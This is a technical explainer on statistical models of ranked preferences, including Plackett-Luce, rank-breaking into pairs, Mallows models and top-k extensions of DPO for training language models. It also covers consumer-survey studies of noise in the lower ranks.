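Suppose A, B and C are equally good. A beats each of the others half the time, but if A beat B, the chance that A also beat C rises to two thirds. Under the Plackett-Luce model, each answer gets one noisy score per ranking, so a lucky score for A helps it in every comparison. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) points out the same dependence for pairs taken from a single choice among three or more items.

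Some combinations of results are also impossible, because if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking must put A above C. The 36 pairs among nine answers could come out in about 69 billion ways if they were independent, but there are only 362,880 possible rankings of nine answers.

This dependence does not by itself bias the estimates. Under the Plackett-Luce model, A ranks above B with the Bradley-Terry probability regardless of how many other answers are in the ranking. At the true utilities, the push from each pair therefore averages zero. The total push also averages zero, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent. The estimates therefore approach the true utilities as the number of rankings grows. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) treats splitting as a case of a general technique, multiplying the probabilities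 of parts of the data as if those parts were independent.

The dependence reduces the information in the pairs. With four equally good answers, one pair carries 0.5 units of Fisher information, so six independent pairs would carry 3. In a split ranking, each answer gets a push of +0.5 for every answer below it and −0.5 for every answer above it. The four pushes are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and their squares add up to 5, compared with an average of 3 for independent pairs. This extra noise reduces the estimator's information from 3 to 3²/5 = 1.8. For nine answers, the same calculation gives 18²/60 = 5.4.

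| Answers ranked | Pairs | Information if the pairs were independent | Information from splitting | Information from the full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.167 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.917 |
| 9 | 36 | 18 | 5.4 | 6.171 |

At equal utilities, splitting loses 6% of the information in a ranking of four and 12.5% of the information in a ranking of nine. The loss approaches a quarter as rankings get longer, because splitting gives too much weight to the top of the ranking. Choosing the best of nine answers produces eight pairs, while choosing between the last two produces only one. But the first choice carries 0.89 units of information, less than twice the 0.5 units in the last choice. The extra weight could be an advantage if people rank the lower places less carefully.

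The effect on stated certainty is larger. An analyst who treats the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as independent will claim 18 units of information instead of 5.4, so the standard errors will be too small by a factor of 1.8. A 95% interval will then contain the true value only 72% of the time, or 87% for rankings of four. The analyst can correct this by measuring how much the total push varies from one ranking to the next and calculating the standard errors from that.

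Ranking is still an efficient way to collect data. Once split into pairs, a ranking of nine answers is worth about 11 independent pairs. Collecting those pairs separately would require labelers to read 22 answers instead of nine.

We can use the same reasoning to check the weights in OpenAI's loss. At equal utilities, the best weight for a pair is the information it would carry if the pairs were independent, divided by the sum of the squared pushes. That weight is 3/5 for rankings of four and 18/60 for rankings of nine, so a pair from nine answers should count half as much as a pair from four. OpenAI's formula counts it only a sixth as much, which undervalues the longer rankings. However, this argument is about precision in large samples, and OpenAI's immediate problem was overfitting.

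### Splitting against the full likelihood

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two methods for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of d fixed features of the prompt and answer. Only the weights are learned. In a language model, the features could be the inputs to the final layer. If the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, both methods converge to the true weights. The bound on the error is proportional to the square root of d/n, where n is the number of rankings, not pairs.

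Zhu and colleagues' bound for a finite number of rankings is worse for the full likelihood than for the pairwise one, because it includes an extra factor of K². They think the extra factor comes from a loose proof. A comparison of the exact variances in large samples favours the full likelihood, in line with the general theory of maximum likelihood.

They also ran a simulation with three features and rankings of four or nine answers. They drew the features and true weights from a normal distribution and used between 10 and 500 rankings. Both methods improved with more data, but the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine answers than with four. This matches the pattern in the table above. However, the simulated rankings followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, so the experiment cannot show which method is better for real labelers.

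Zhu and colleagues also show why stated certainty matters. They construct a case with four possible actions in which always choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 units of reward on average, however large the data set. One action appears so rarely in the comparisons that its estimate can be far too high. A cautious method avoids this problem by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate. The margin would be too small if an analyst calculated it as if all the pairs were independent.

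Splitting may be better when the Plackett-Luce model is wrong, because it needs the right formula only for a choice between two answers, while a full likelihood needs one for a choice among nine. Splitting into all pairs also gives the correct tie in the earlier example of A, its copy and B. But if people's tastes differ, even the pairs may not fit a single set of utilities.

Splitting complete rankings into pairs saves almost no computing time, because once the network has calculated the K rewards, the full likelihood needs only K − 1 more sums of exponentials. Some methods from 2026, such as MoPLEx and STAIF, keep the set of answers whole. A 2025 experiment compared training on all pairs with training on only the top two of five answers.

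### Splits that give the wrong odds

Splitting a complete ranking into pairs works because every pair appears in the data, whatever the order of the ranking. Other kinds of feedback produce only some of the pairs, and which pairs they produce can depend on the ranking itself.

Suppose A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, and people say only which option is worst. If the answer is C, it seems natural to record "A over C" and "B over C". A and B are compared only when one of them is the worst. B comes last with probability 0.286:

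4/7 × 1/3 (for the order A, C, B) + 1/7 × 4/6 (for the order C, A, B)

A comes last with probability 0.105. So the recorded share of A over B is 0.286/(0.286 + 0.105) = 0.732, while the true value is 4/6 = 0.667. As the data grow, the estimated weights approach 5.82, 2.13 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 1.

The answer "C is worst" is still useful evidence. Its correct likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of the two full rankings it allows, ABC and BAC, and fitting that sum gives consistent estimates. It is wrong to treat the two implied pairs, A over C and B over C, as ordinary comparisons.

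The next table shows how often each option beats another in the recorded pairs, for several ways of splitting a ranking of these three options.

| Pairs recorded from each ranking | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| First place over second and third | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| Second place over third | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| First and second place over third | 0.732 | 0.853 | 0.681 |
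| First over second, and second over third | 0.633 | 0.733 | 0.648 |
| First place over second | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.545 |

The first three ways give the true values. The others don't, and the last row shows why most clearly. B comes second with probability 2/3 when A comes first, while A comes second with probability 4/5 when B comes first. A's wins over B are therefore more likely to be left out than its losses to B, which makes A look weaker than it is.

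Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013), state that a split is consistent under the Plackett-Luce model if and only if the recorded pairs favour one option over another in the ratio of their weights, for every two options. They prove that this condition holds when a split compares the option in one chosen place with every option below it. The person fills that place by choosing among all the remaining options, and the odds between any two of them equal the ratio of their weights.

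Splits of this kind can be combined. Using every place gives all pairs, and using the first k places gives the pairs implied by a top-k ranking. For example, if A is ranked first and B second among A, B, C and D, an analyst can record A over B, C and D, and B over C and D. An analyst can also safely use only the later places, such as the order of the bottom three options among themselves. Comparing only neighbours in the ranking gives the wrong odds unless all the utilities are equal.

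In *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (2014), Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia prove that no other splits are consistent under the Plackett-Luce model. A consistent split that compares one place with any lower place must compare it with every lower place. A split that uses only one pair of places is therefore consistent only if that pair is the last two. An example in the paper gives the first two places instead, which contradicts the theorem and the last row of the table.

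The right split depends on the distribution of the noise. If the Gumbel distribution is flipped, so that unusually low scores are more common than unusually high ones, the rule is reversed and comparing the worst option with all the others becomes consistent. With normally distributed noise, only the split into all pairs works. Splitting into all pairs is therefore safest when the ranking is complete and the noise distribution is uncertain, as long as the formula for each pair matches the noise.

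Azari Soufiani and colleagues split rankings into pairs mainly because it is fast. For m options, each step of the standard algorithm for fitting the Plackett-Luce model took time proportional to m³ per ranking. Counting all the pairs in a ranking takes time proportional to m² and is done only once. In simulations with up to 1,000 rankings, their method was about as accurate as maximum likelihood when it used all pairs, but clearly less accurate when it used only pairs of neighbours.

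Azari Soufiani and colleagues repeated the test on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating the maximum likelihood fit to all the data as the truth. Maximum likelihood did best, using all pairs came second, and the estimates from neighbouring pairs did not converge. They attribute the difference from the simulations to the Plackett-Luce model's poor fit to the sushi data. When the model is wrong, the methods can converge to different utilities, and a benchmark derived from one method will favour that method.

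### Choosing and weighting pairs from other partial orders

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, apply the rule to partial orders of any shape. They call an option a separator if its position relative to every other option is known and at least one option ranks below it. The analyst records each separator as beating everything below it and discards all other pairs.

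In their example, a person puts A above B and D, B above C, C and D above E, and E above F. These statements imply 13 pairs. A is a separator because it ranks above all the others, and E is one because A, B, C and D rank above it and F ranks below. B is not, because its order relative to D is unknown. The method keeps A's five wins and E's win over F, and discards the other seven pairs. It discards even "B over E", although that follows from the person's statements, because recording it would repeat the mistake of the "which is worst?" example.

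Like the sum over completions, this method requires that the form of a person's answer not depend on their ranking. A questionnaire that asks everyone which items they rank first and fifth meets this requirement.

Any positive weights give consistent estimates if all the pairs from one separator get the same weight. Khetan and Oh derive the weights that give the smallest bound on the error. If a person saw K options and the separator is in place p, each of its pairs gets the weight

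1 / (K − p)

The weight of each win is one over the number of options below the separator, so the weights for each separator add up to 1. In the example, each of A's five wins has a weight of 1/5, and E's single win has a weight of 1.

These weights also correct most of the imbalance in InstructGPT's rankings. When the answers have equal utilities, the weighted pairs keep about 97% of the information in a ranking of either four or nine answers. Counting all pairs equally keeps 94% for four answers and 87.5% for nine. Developers who prefer to train on pairs could therefore recover most of the lost precision by changing the weights.

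Khetan and Oh tested the method in simulations with 1,024 items. When simulated people ranked their favourites among 128 randomly chosen items, the weighted pairs were as accurate as maximum likelihood and more accurate than equally weighted pairs. The 2013 method of Azari Soufiani and colleagues was about four times as fast but had larger errors.

The weights mattered most when some people answered much longer questions than others. In one simulation, 1,024 people each ranked their top eight out of 128 items, and another 81,920 people each picked the better of two. Each top-eight ranking implies 988 pairs, so the long rankings supplied over 92% of the pairs but only 8,192 of the 90,112 choices. With equal weights, the long rankings dominated the estimate, and the mean squared error was about ten times as large as with Khetan and Oh's weights.

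Another simulation compared consistent and inconsistent splits. Each person's answer revealed which items were in eight randomly chosen places out of 128. With the separator method, which is consistent, the error kept falling in inverse proportion to the number of people. With an inconsistent split into the same number of randomly chosen pairs, the estimates did not converge to the true utilities. In small samples, however, an inconsistent split can have the smaller error because its estimates vary less.

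The position of the separators matters too. For the same number of separators, errors were smaller when they were spread over the whole ranking than when they were all at the top, because weak items rarely reach the top places. Putting them all at the bottom was worse. When people ranked only their bottom eight out of 128, about 200 of the strongest items appeared in no usable pair. The estimates were good for only the weakest 400 or so items, and more data barely reduced the overall error. Error bounds for this kind of data also depend on which people compare which items.

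Khetan and Oh then used the sushi data, again treating the maximum likelihood fit to all 5,000 rankings as the truth. Their estimates were closer to that fit than those of the 2013 method, which is not surprising because their method closely imitates maximum likelihood. The 2013 method did slightly better when the estimates were compared with people's actual rankings. Its average correlation with the complete rankings was 0.315, against 0.309 for both the weighted pairs and maximum likelihood, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The differences are small, but they give no reason to prefer the weighted pairs for predicting how people rank sushi.

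Splitting is easiest to justify when the full likelihood is hard to calculate. Suppose people report which item is in place p and which items are above and below it, without ordering either group. The full likelihood then sums over all (p − 1)! orders of the items above, which is 362,880 terms when p = 10. Splitting needs only one term for each item below. Khetan and Oh's bounds suggest that splitting increases the mean squared error by at most a factor of about p, ignoring logarithmic factors. The loss of accuracy can be large, but an analyst with plenty of data may accept it to make the calculation possible.

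Some partial orders have no separators. In the earlier six-item example from Khetan and Oh's other 2016 paper, only item 6 has a known place, and nothing is below it. A consistent split into pairs would have to discard the whole answer. Khetan and Oh instead split it into two comparisons between groups, with items 1 and 2 ranked above the other four, and items 3, 4 and 5 ranked above item 6. The likelihood of each comparison is a sum over the possible orders within the higher-ranked group, which takes two terms for the first comparison and six for the second. The analyst can limit the size of these groups. A higher limit uses more of the data but takes more computing time.

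## Training a language model on the top two of five answers (2025)

For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and then used it to train the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferences. Meta used DPO for its Llama 3 models. The method was originally for pairs, and developers with longer rankings usually reduce them to pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) extends DPO to winner-only feedback and top-k rankings in a framework called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization.

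### The model's own probabilities as utilities

Reinforcement learning with a reward model looks for a language model that earns a high average reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. A constant β sets the penalty for moving away. The problem has an exact solution. The best language model takes the reference model's probability of each answer y to a prompt x, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

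r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / πref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where π is the trained model, πref is the reference model and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. An answer therefore has a high utility if the trained model is much more likely to write it than the reference model was. Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over all possible texts. But it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on differences. DPO uses the remaining term as the utility:

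s(y) = β log [π(y | x) / πref(y | x)]

Training then adjusts the language model to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

Suppose β is 0.1 and people prefer answer A to answer B by 4 to 1, a utility gap of 1.39. To match these odds, training must raise the probability of A relative to B by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. If A is 300 tokens long and B's probability stays the same, each token of A only needs to become about 5% more likely.

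### From a pair to a top two

The same substitution works for any choice model in which the probability of a reply depends only on the utilities of the answers shown, as long as the log-likelihood has a simple slope. Suppose a labeler sees five answers, A to E, and replies "A is best, then B". Under the Plackett-Luce model, the loss is

loss = −log [exp(s(A)) / sum of exp(s) over A, B, C, D, E] − log [exp(s(B)) / sum of exp(s) over B, C, D, E]

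Tang and Feng call this the multinomial logit objective, after the economists' name for the model of a single choice. It reduces to DPO when there are only two answers. Without the second term, the objective is the winner-only loss OpenAI used in 2019, with s in place of the reward model's output.

### A model that uses only order

Tang and Feng compare the logit with a Mallows model, which starts from one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. A ranking at distance d has a probability proportional to φᵈ, where the dispersion φ lies between 0 and 1. Almost everyone gives the central ranking when φ is small, but rankings become almost random as φ approaches 1.

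The classic distance from a central ranking, Kendall's tau, counts the pairs of options that are in a different order. When people see only some of the options, the probability of their choice under this distance is a sum over full rankings that is usually hard to simplify. *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (Feng and Tang, 2022) avoids this problem by using another distance, the reverse major index. An option adds to this distance if the option directly below it is higher in the central ranking, and the amount it adds is the number of options below it. If the central ranking is ABCD, BACD has a distance of 3 and ABDC has a distance of 1, while Kendall's tau is 1 for both.

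With this distance, the probability of picking option y from n options is

P(y is the favourite) = φᵈ / (1 + φ + … + φⁿ⁻¹)

where d is the number of options on offer that the central ranking places above y. For a top two, the exponent is the number of unlisted options that the central ranking places above the runner-up, plus n − 1 if the two listed options are in the wrong order. The denominator is multiplied by 1 + φ + … + φⁿ⁻².

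The next table compares this model at φ = 1/2 to a Plackett-Luce model in which A, B, C and D have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. These weights give both models the same probabilities for the favourite of the four.

| Reply | Plackett-Luce | Mallows, reverse major index |
|---|---|---|
| A is the favourite of the four | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| A over B, with only these two shown | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A over D, with only these two shown | 0.889 | 0.667 |
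| "A, then B" | 0.305 | 0.305 |
| "B, then A" | 0.194 | 0.038 |
| "B, then C" | 0.048 | 0.152 |

The models assign different probabilities to ranking mistakes. In the Plackett-Luce model, people often confuse A with B but rarely confuse A with D. In the Mallows model, a person shown two answers picks the worse one a third of the time, however large the gap in quality. Tang and Feng argue that ignoring the size of the gap makes the Mallows model robust to noisy feedback and to errors in the assumed utilities.

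The last two rows show a stranger assumption of the Mallows model, that someone who picks B first is four times as likely to name C next as A. In the Plackett-Luce model, that person will probably name A. The Mallows model favors C because it counts moving A from first place to last (BCDA) as a distance of only 1, but swapping A and B as 3. That preference for C is hard to believe of a labeler who finds A and B about equally good.

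The Mallows model also drops independence of irrelevant alternatives, but this does not solve the problem of duplicates. For example, if B wins a third of the time against A alone, adding a copy of A ranked just below the original cuts B's share to a seventh. In a Plackett-Luce model with weights 2 for A and 1 for B, B's share would fall only to a fifth.

### What smoothing puts back

For the reply "A is best, then B" out of five answers, the Mallows loss is

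−log φ(x) × [4 if s(B) > s(A), plus 1 for each of C, D and E that has a higher s than B]

Training cannot use this loss directly. It changes only when two answers swap places, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for improvement. Tang and Feng replace each yes-or-no condition with the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)):

−log φ(x) × [4σ(s(B) − s(A)) + σ(s(C) − s(B)) + σ(s(D) − s(B)) + σ(s(E) − s(B))]

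This makes the loss depend on the size of the gaps again. Tang and Feng consider this an advantage, because training now pushes the model to separate the answers clearly even when they are already in the right order. But the loss is no longer the exact likelihood of the Mallows model, so the theoretical contrast between order and size does not fully apply to the experiment.

The losses also differ in how they treat a label that strongly contradicts the model's scores, and this may matter more in practice. Suppose the model scores the rejected answer 4 units above the preferred one. DPO pushes the preferred answer up with a force of 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. Before multiplying by −log φ(x), the smoothed Mallows loss pushes with a force of only 0.02, and its force peaks at 0.25, when the two scores are equal. It therefore largely ignores labels that strongly contradict the model's scores,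 which helps if the labels are wrong but hurts if the scores are.

The factor −log φ(x) gives more weight to prompts on which people are likely to agree. Tang and Feng have no measurements of this agreement, so they estimate it from the language model's uncertainty about the next token, a method from *MallowsPO* (2024), which applied Mallows models to pairs of answers. If the model is nearly certain of the next token throughout each answer, they treat the prompt as one on which people mostly agree. This estimate is rough, since a model can be nearly certain of the next token even when the question divides people.

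### The experiment

Tang and Feng fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct using about 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback data set. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and Tang and Feng ranked them by their scores from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They then reduced each ranking to the form each method needed. DPO received only the best and worst answers, as is common in DPO research.

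They tested the trained models on two benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini judging the answers in both. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo and also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for differences in answer length. Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 technical problems with those of an earlier GPT-4.

| Training method | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
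|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 |
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Logit, winner only | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Logit, top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows, best against worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows, winner only | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

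The Mallows model trained on the top two answers beats DPO by 12.8 points on the raw AlpacaEval win rate. Changing the loss accounts for 8.5 of those points, which the Mallows model gains even when it learns from the same best-against-worst pairs as DPO. The richer feedback adds the other 4.3. Adding the runner-up does not help the logit on AlpacaEval. At equal utilities, the top two of five carry 1.55 units of Fisher information, compared with 0.8 for the winner alone. That extra information should have helped if a shortage of labels had been the main constraint.

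After the correction for length, the Mallows model with a top two beats DPO by only 0.7 points, and the logit with a top two falls 1.1 points behind DPO. Much of the raw improvement therefore probably comes from longer answers. SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token, has the highest length-controlled score, at 44.2%.

The results also depend on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged the Arena-Hard answers instead, the Mallows model trained on top-two rankings won 25.8% of comparisons and DPO won 25.9%. The Mallows model trained on pairs did best, with 27.4%.

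Results on other language models are also mixed. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the Mallows model with a top two has a higher raw AlpacaEval win rate than DPO (59.8% against 56.1%) but a lower length-controlled one (55.6% against 58.0%). With Mistral-7B, its raw AlpacaEval win rate is much higher than DPO's (37.6% against 19.9%), and its length-controlled rate is about 6 points higher. On Arena-Hard, however, it only matches DPO and scores below SimPO (16.9% against 19.3%).

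Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, compared the Mallows and logit losses again on four language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1,675 prompts with five ranked answers each. The Mallows loss had the higher AlpacaEval win rate on all four, by 2 to 14 points. The win rates are measured against each model's own untrained version and are not corrected for length.

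Haldar and colleagues also propose two losses, which raise the scores of high-ranked answers and lower those of low-ranked ones. Both beat the Mallows loss on all four models. One uses the sigmoid function and, like the smoothed Mallows loss, pushes only weakly on answers with extreme scores. It came first on three models despite having no central ranking and no weight for disagreement, which suggests that the shape of the loss may matter more than the Mallows account of how people choose. But the other loss does not limit its push in this way and came first on the fourth model, so limiting the push cannot be the whole explanation.

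### Why the split into pairs did badly

Ranking the top two of five answers implies seven pairwise comparisons. In theory, splitting the ranking into these pairs gives consistent estimates under the Plackett-Luce model, while recording only the best answer against the worst exaggerates the gaps in utility. Yet DPO did worse with the seven pairs than with the best-worst pair alone, by 1.7 points on the raw AlpacaEval win rate and 8.2 points on the length-controlled one. Training took 11.5 hours with the seven pairs, 1.5 hours with the single pair, and 3.5 hours with the top-two losses.

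The theory is of limited use here because these rankings contain none of the noise it assumes. The reward model always ranks the higher-scoring answer first, however small the difference in scores. No finite set of utilities fits such data best, so the results depend on when training stops.

Overfitting is a more likely explanation. A and B each appear in four of the seven pairs, and repeated answers had caused the same problem for InstructGPT's reward model. Consistent with this, DPO trained on all seven pairs also did poorly on new UltraFeedback prompts, where its win rate was 52.0%, compared with 62.4% for DPO trained on single pairs.

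Haldar and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of splitting rankings into pairs. They gave DPO on pairs and the Plackett-Luce loss on whole rankings the same number of training steps, then measured how well each model's probabilities reproduced the reward model's order. Whole rankings did slightly better. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the average rank correlation was 0.453 for whole rankings and 0.448 for pairs. On one with 0.5 billion, it was 0.113 and 0.100. Tang and Feng measured a different outcome, so the comparison between the two studies is only suggestive.

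### How many places to use

Tang and Feng also tested how much of each ranking to use, with the Mallows loss throughout.

| Answers per prompt | Places used | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Winner | 50.5 | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| 3 | Top two | 49.7 | 39.6 | 36.9 |
| 5 | Winner | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| 5 | Top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |
| 5 | Top three | 52.6 | 41.1 | 37.7 |
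| 5 | Top four | 51.1 | 39.9 | 37.4 |

With five answers, training on the top two gave the best results on both AlpacaEval measures. The differences in the raw measure are small compared with its standard error of about 1.7 points. The length-controlled differences are larger than their standard error of about 0.3 points, but that error reflects only the choice of questions, not variation between training runs. On Arena-Hard, training on the top three did slightly better than training on the top two, but all the 95% intervals overlap. With three answers, training on the winner alone did better on AlpacaEval than training on the top two.

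Tang and Feng suggest that picking the best few answers is easy, while ordering the rest is harder, so a longer ranking adds noise or burdens the people who provide it. This is plausible for human labelers, but in this experiment the reward model ranked the answers by scoring each one separately, so ordering the fourth and fifth took no more effort than ordering the first and second.

The explanation could still be partly right if the reward model often ranks two similar answers in the opposite order from people. Its scores can be very close, and Haldar and colleagues found exact ties in 11.5% of their sets of five answers with the same model, partly because it calculated scores with low numerical precision. But close scores are not especially common at the bottom. If five scores come from a normal distribution, the average gap between fourth and fifth place is the same as between first and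 second, about 0.67 standard deviations. The average gaps on either side of third place are smaller, about 0.50.

The Mallows loss itself offers another explanation. With winner-only feedback, it compares A with each of the other four answers. With a top two, it compares A only with B, and B with the other three. With a top four, it compares only neighbours:

4σ(s(B) − s(A)) + 3σ(s(C) − s(B)) + 2σ(s(D) − s(C)) + σ(s(E) − s(D))

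Using more places therefore adds information about order but also removes direct comparisons between good and bad answers. The Plackett-Luce loss keeps all five answers in its first fraction, however many places it uses, so running the same test with that loss would help separate the two explanations. Tang and Feng tested it only for the winner and the top two.

Haldar and colleagues found that, with the Plackett-Luce loss and their own sigmoid loss, ranking more answers improved both the rank correlation and the model's ability to identify the best answer. They had removed every ranking in which two neighbouring scores were tied or less than 0.5 apart, which left 2,279 of 3,854 prompts. This removed close calls that could have added noise, so the result is compatible with Tang and Feng's explanation. It does not directly test top-k rankings, because they varied how many answers were ranked,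 not how many places they used from a fixed set of five. Bai et al. (2026) likewise found, in *Towards Better Optimization for Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*, that training image generation models on whole rankings gave better results than DPO on pairs.

The case for stopping early is stronger when the lower places are poorly known. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, train language models to sort lists of items instead of writing answers. They also extend DPO with the Plackett-Luce formula for a top-k ranking, and they let k vary from one query to the next. They focus on the top k because users mostly care about the top results, which would be a reason even if every label were correct, and because feedback on the items further down is often imprecise.

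Other methods use the whole ranking but treat its places differently. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, train on a measure from search engine research that gives more weight to mistakes near the top. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) prepares the model for noisy rankings by adding a correction to the Plackett-Luce loss for the worst possible ranking of the same answers. That ranking is easy to find without trying every order, because it lists the answers from the model's lowest score to its highest.

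Partial rankings other than top-k can also train a language model. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses several automatic checks of each answer, which may disagree about which of two answers is better. Its loss accepts any partial order of the answers to a prompt and adds up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of every full ranking consistent with that order. Five answers have at most 120 such rankings.

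## Consumer surveys in which the lower ranks are less reliable

A reward model ranked the answers in the top-two experiment, so the results cannot show whether people order their lower choices less carefully. Economists and marketing researchers have studied that question in consumer surveys since the early 1980s.

In 1981, Beggs, Cardell and Hausman fitted the Plackett-Luce model, which economists also call the rank-ordered logit, to people's rankings of hypothetical vehicles. *Willingness to Pay for Electric Vehicles and Their Attributes*, a later study of the same market, describes their sample as households that owned several cars and had driving habits suited to an electric one. Even among these households, the predicted market share for electric cars was low, mainly because people worried about range, and tastes varied widely. Few electric cars were on sale, so researchers had to rely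 on surveys, and a ranking gave them more information about each household than its first choice alone.

In 1982, Chapman and Staelin published a procedure for using this extra information and asked how many ranks to use. If the Plackett-Luce model is correct, using more ranks makes the estimates more precise without changing the utilities they approach. Since 1982, however, researchers have repeatedly found that the estimated utilities often shrink towards zero as they add each lower rank, according to *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014). The usual explanation is that people know what they like best but find the rest hard to order.

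### How noisy lower ranks shrink the utilities

Suppose A's utility is 1 higher than B's. With the standard amount of noise, a person puts them in the right order with probability 0.731. Doubling the noise has the same effect as halving the gap, so the probability falls to 0.622. Now suppose half of the comparisons between A and B come from the top of people's lists and half from the bottom, where the noise is twice as large. A wins 67.7% of them. A model with one noise level estimates the gap as 0.74 instead of 1, and more data does not correct the error.

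An analyst can therefore get a more accurate estimate by discarding comparisons from the lower ranks. Suppose each person supplies one comparison of this kind from the top of the list and one from the bottom. Using both cuts the variance of the estimate by more than half, but the estimate then converges to 0.74 instead of the true value of 1. With more than about 40 people, this bias outweighs the gain in precision. With 1,000 people, the typical error is 0.07 using the top comparisons alone and 0.27 using both.

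Shrunken utilities make the predicted market shares too equal, even if they put the options in the right order. Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020) point out in *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity* that a company using these predictions would overestimate the demand for its unpopular products.

### Dropping ranks or measuring their noise

The simplest remedy is to drop the lower ranks. Chapman and Staelin's test helps the analyst decide how many ranks to keep. The analyst fits the rankings once with the same utilities at every rank and once with separate utilities for each rank. If the second fit is better by more than chance would explain, the ranks do not all reflect the same utilities.

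Dropping reliable ranks loses a lot of information. Yan and Yoo simulated people who ranked five options exactly as the Plackett-Luce model assumes. Complete rankings from 100 people gave estimates about as precise as favourites from 300 people, so keeping only the favourites would have been like discarding about two thirds of the sample.

Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, instead kept all the ranks and gave each its own noise level. Hausman had applied the approach to the demand for mobile and portable telephones. In the notation of Castelein and colleagues, the probability of choosing option j for place h is

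exp(u(j)/σ(h)) / sum of exp(u/σ(h)) over all options still available

where σ(h) is the noise at that place. The analyst sets σ(1) to 1 and estimates the others from the data. If they all equal 1, the formula is the ordinary Plackett-Luce model.

Castelein and colleagues applied this model to a Dutch survey in which 2,261 people ranked 16 political goals, such as fighting crime and protecting freedom of speech. The noise rose from 1.00 for the first choice to 4.54 for the choice between the last two goals. The table gives their estimates for four places in the ranking. The last column is calculated from all 15 noise levels, treating them as known and the utilities as equal.

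| Place | Noise | Chance of the right order at a gap of 1 | Share of information in this and all higher places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.731 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.36 | 0.676 | 65% |
| 10 | 1.99 | 0.623 | 92% |
| 15 | 4.54 | 0.555 | 100% |

If these noise levels are right, the survey could have stopped after ten places and lost only 8% of the information.

Some utility gaps shrank much more than others. When Castelein and colleagues assumed one noise level, the average gap between the two least popular goals, caring for immigrants and strengthening the defence forces, was 0.77. With separate noise levels, it was 2.22. The gap between two popular goals, maintaining order and fighting unemployment, rose only from 0.35 to 0.40. People mostly choose between unpopular goals when filling the lowest ranks, so noise in those ranks affects the gaps between unpopular goals most.

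The separate noise levels add 14 numbers to estimate and can overcorrect. Castelein and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each made 15 choices between two options, with the same noise in every choice. They estimated the noise of each choice separately and used the lowest estimate as the unit. The lowest estimate tends to be too low by chance, so a true coefficient of 1.00 came out at 1.17 on average, while the ordinary model gave 1.00.

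Hausman and Ruud's formula, which has a different noise level for each place, also changes the account of how people rank. Yan and Yoo note that no random utility model with a single noisy score for each option produces these differences. Under the formula, a person instead makes a series of separate choices with new noise each time. The chance that A ranks above B then depends on which other options are on the list, so an analyst can no longer simply leave out options that a person never saw, or split a ranking into all its pairs, and expect the right odds.

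### Inferring who can rank

A single noise level for each place still treats everybody alike, although one person may rank ten options carefully and another only two. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, infer these differences from the rankings. They assume that each person orders the best k options according to utility and the rest at random, with k unknown. For J options, the probability of a complete ranking from such a person is

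(product of the first k Plackett-Luce fractions) × 1/(J − k)!

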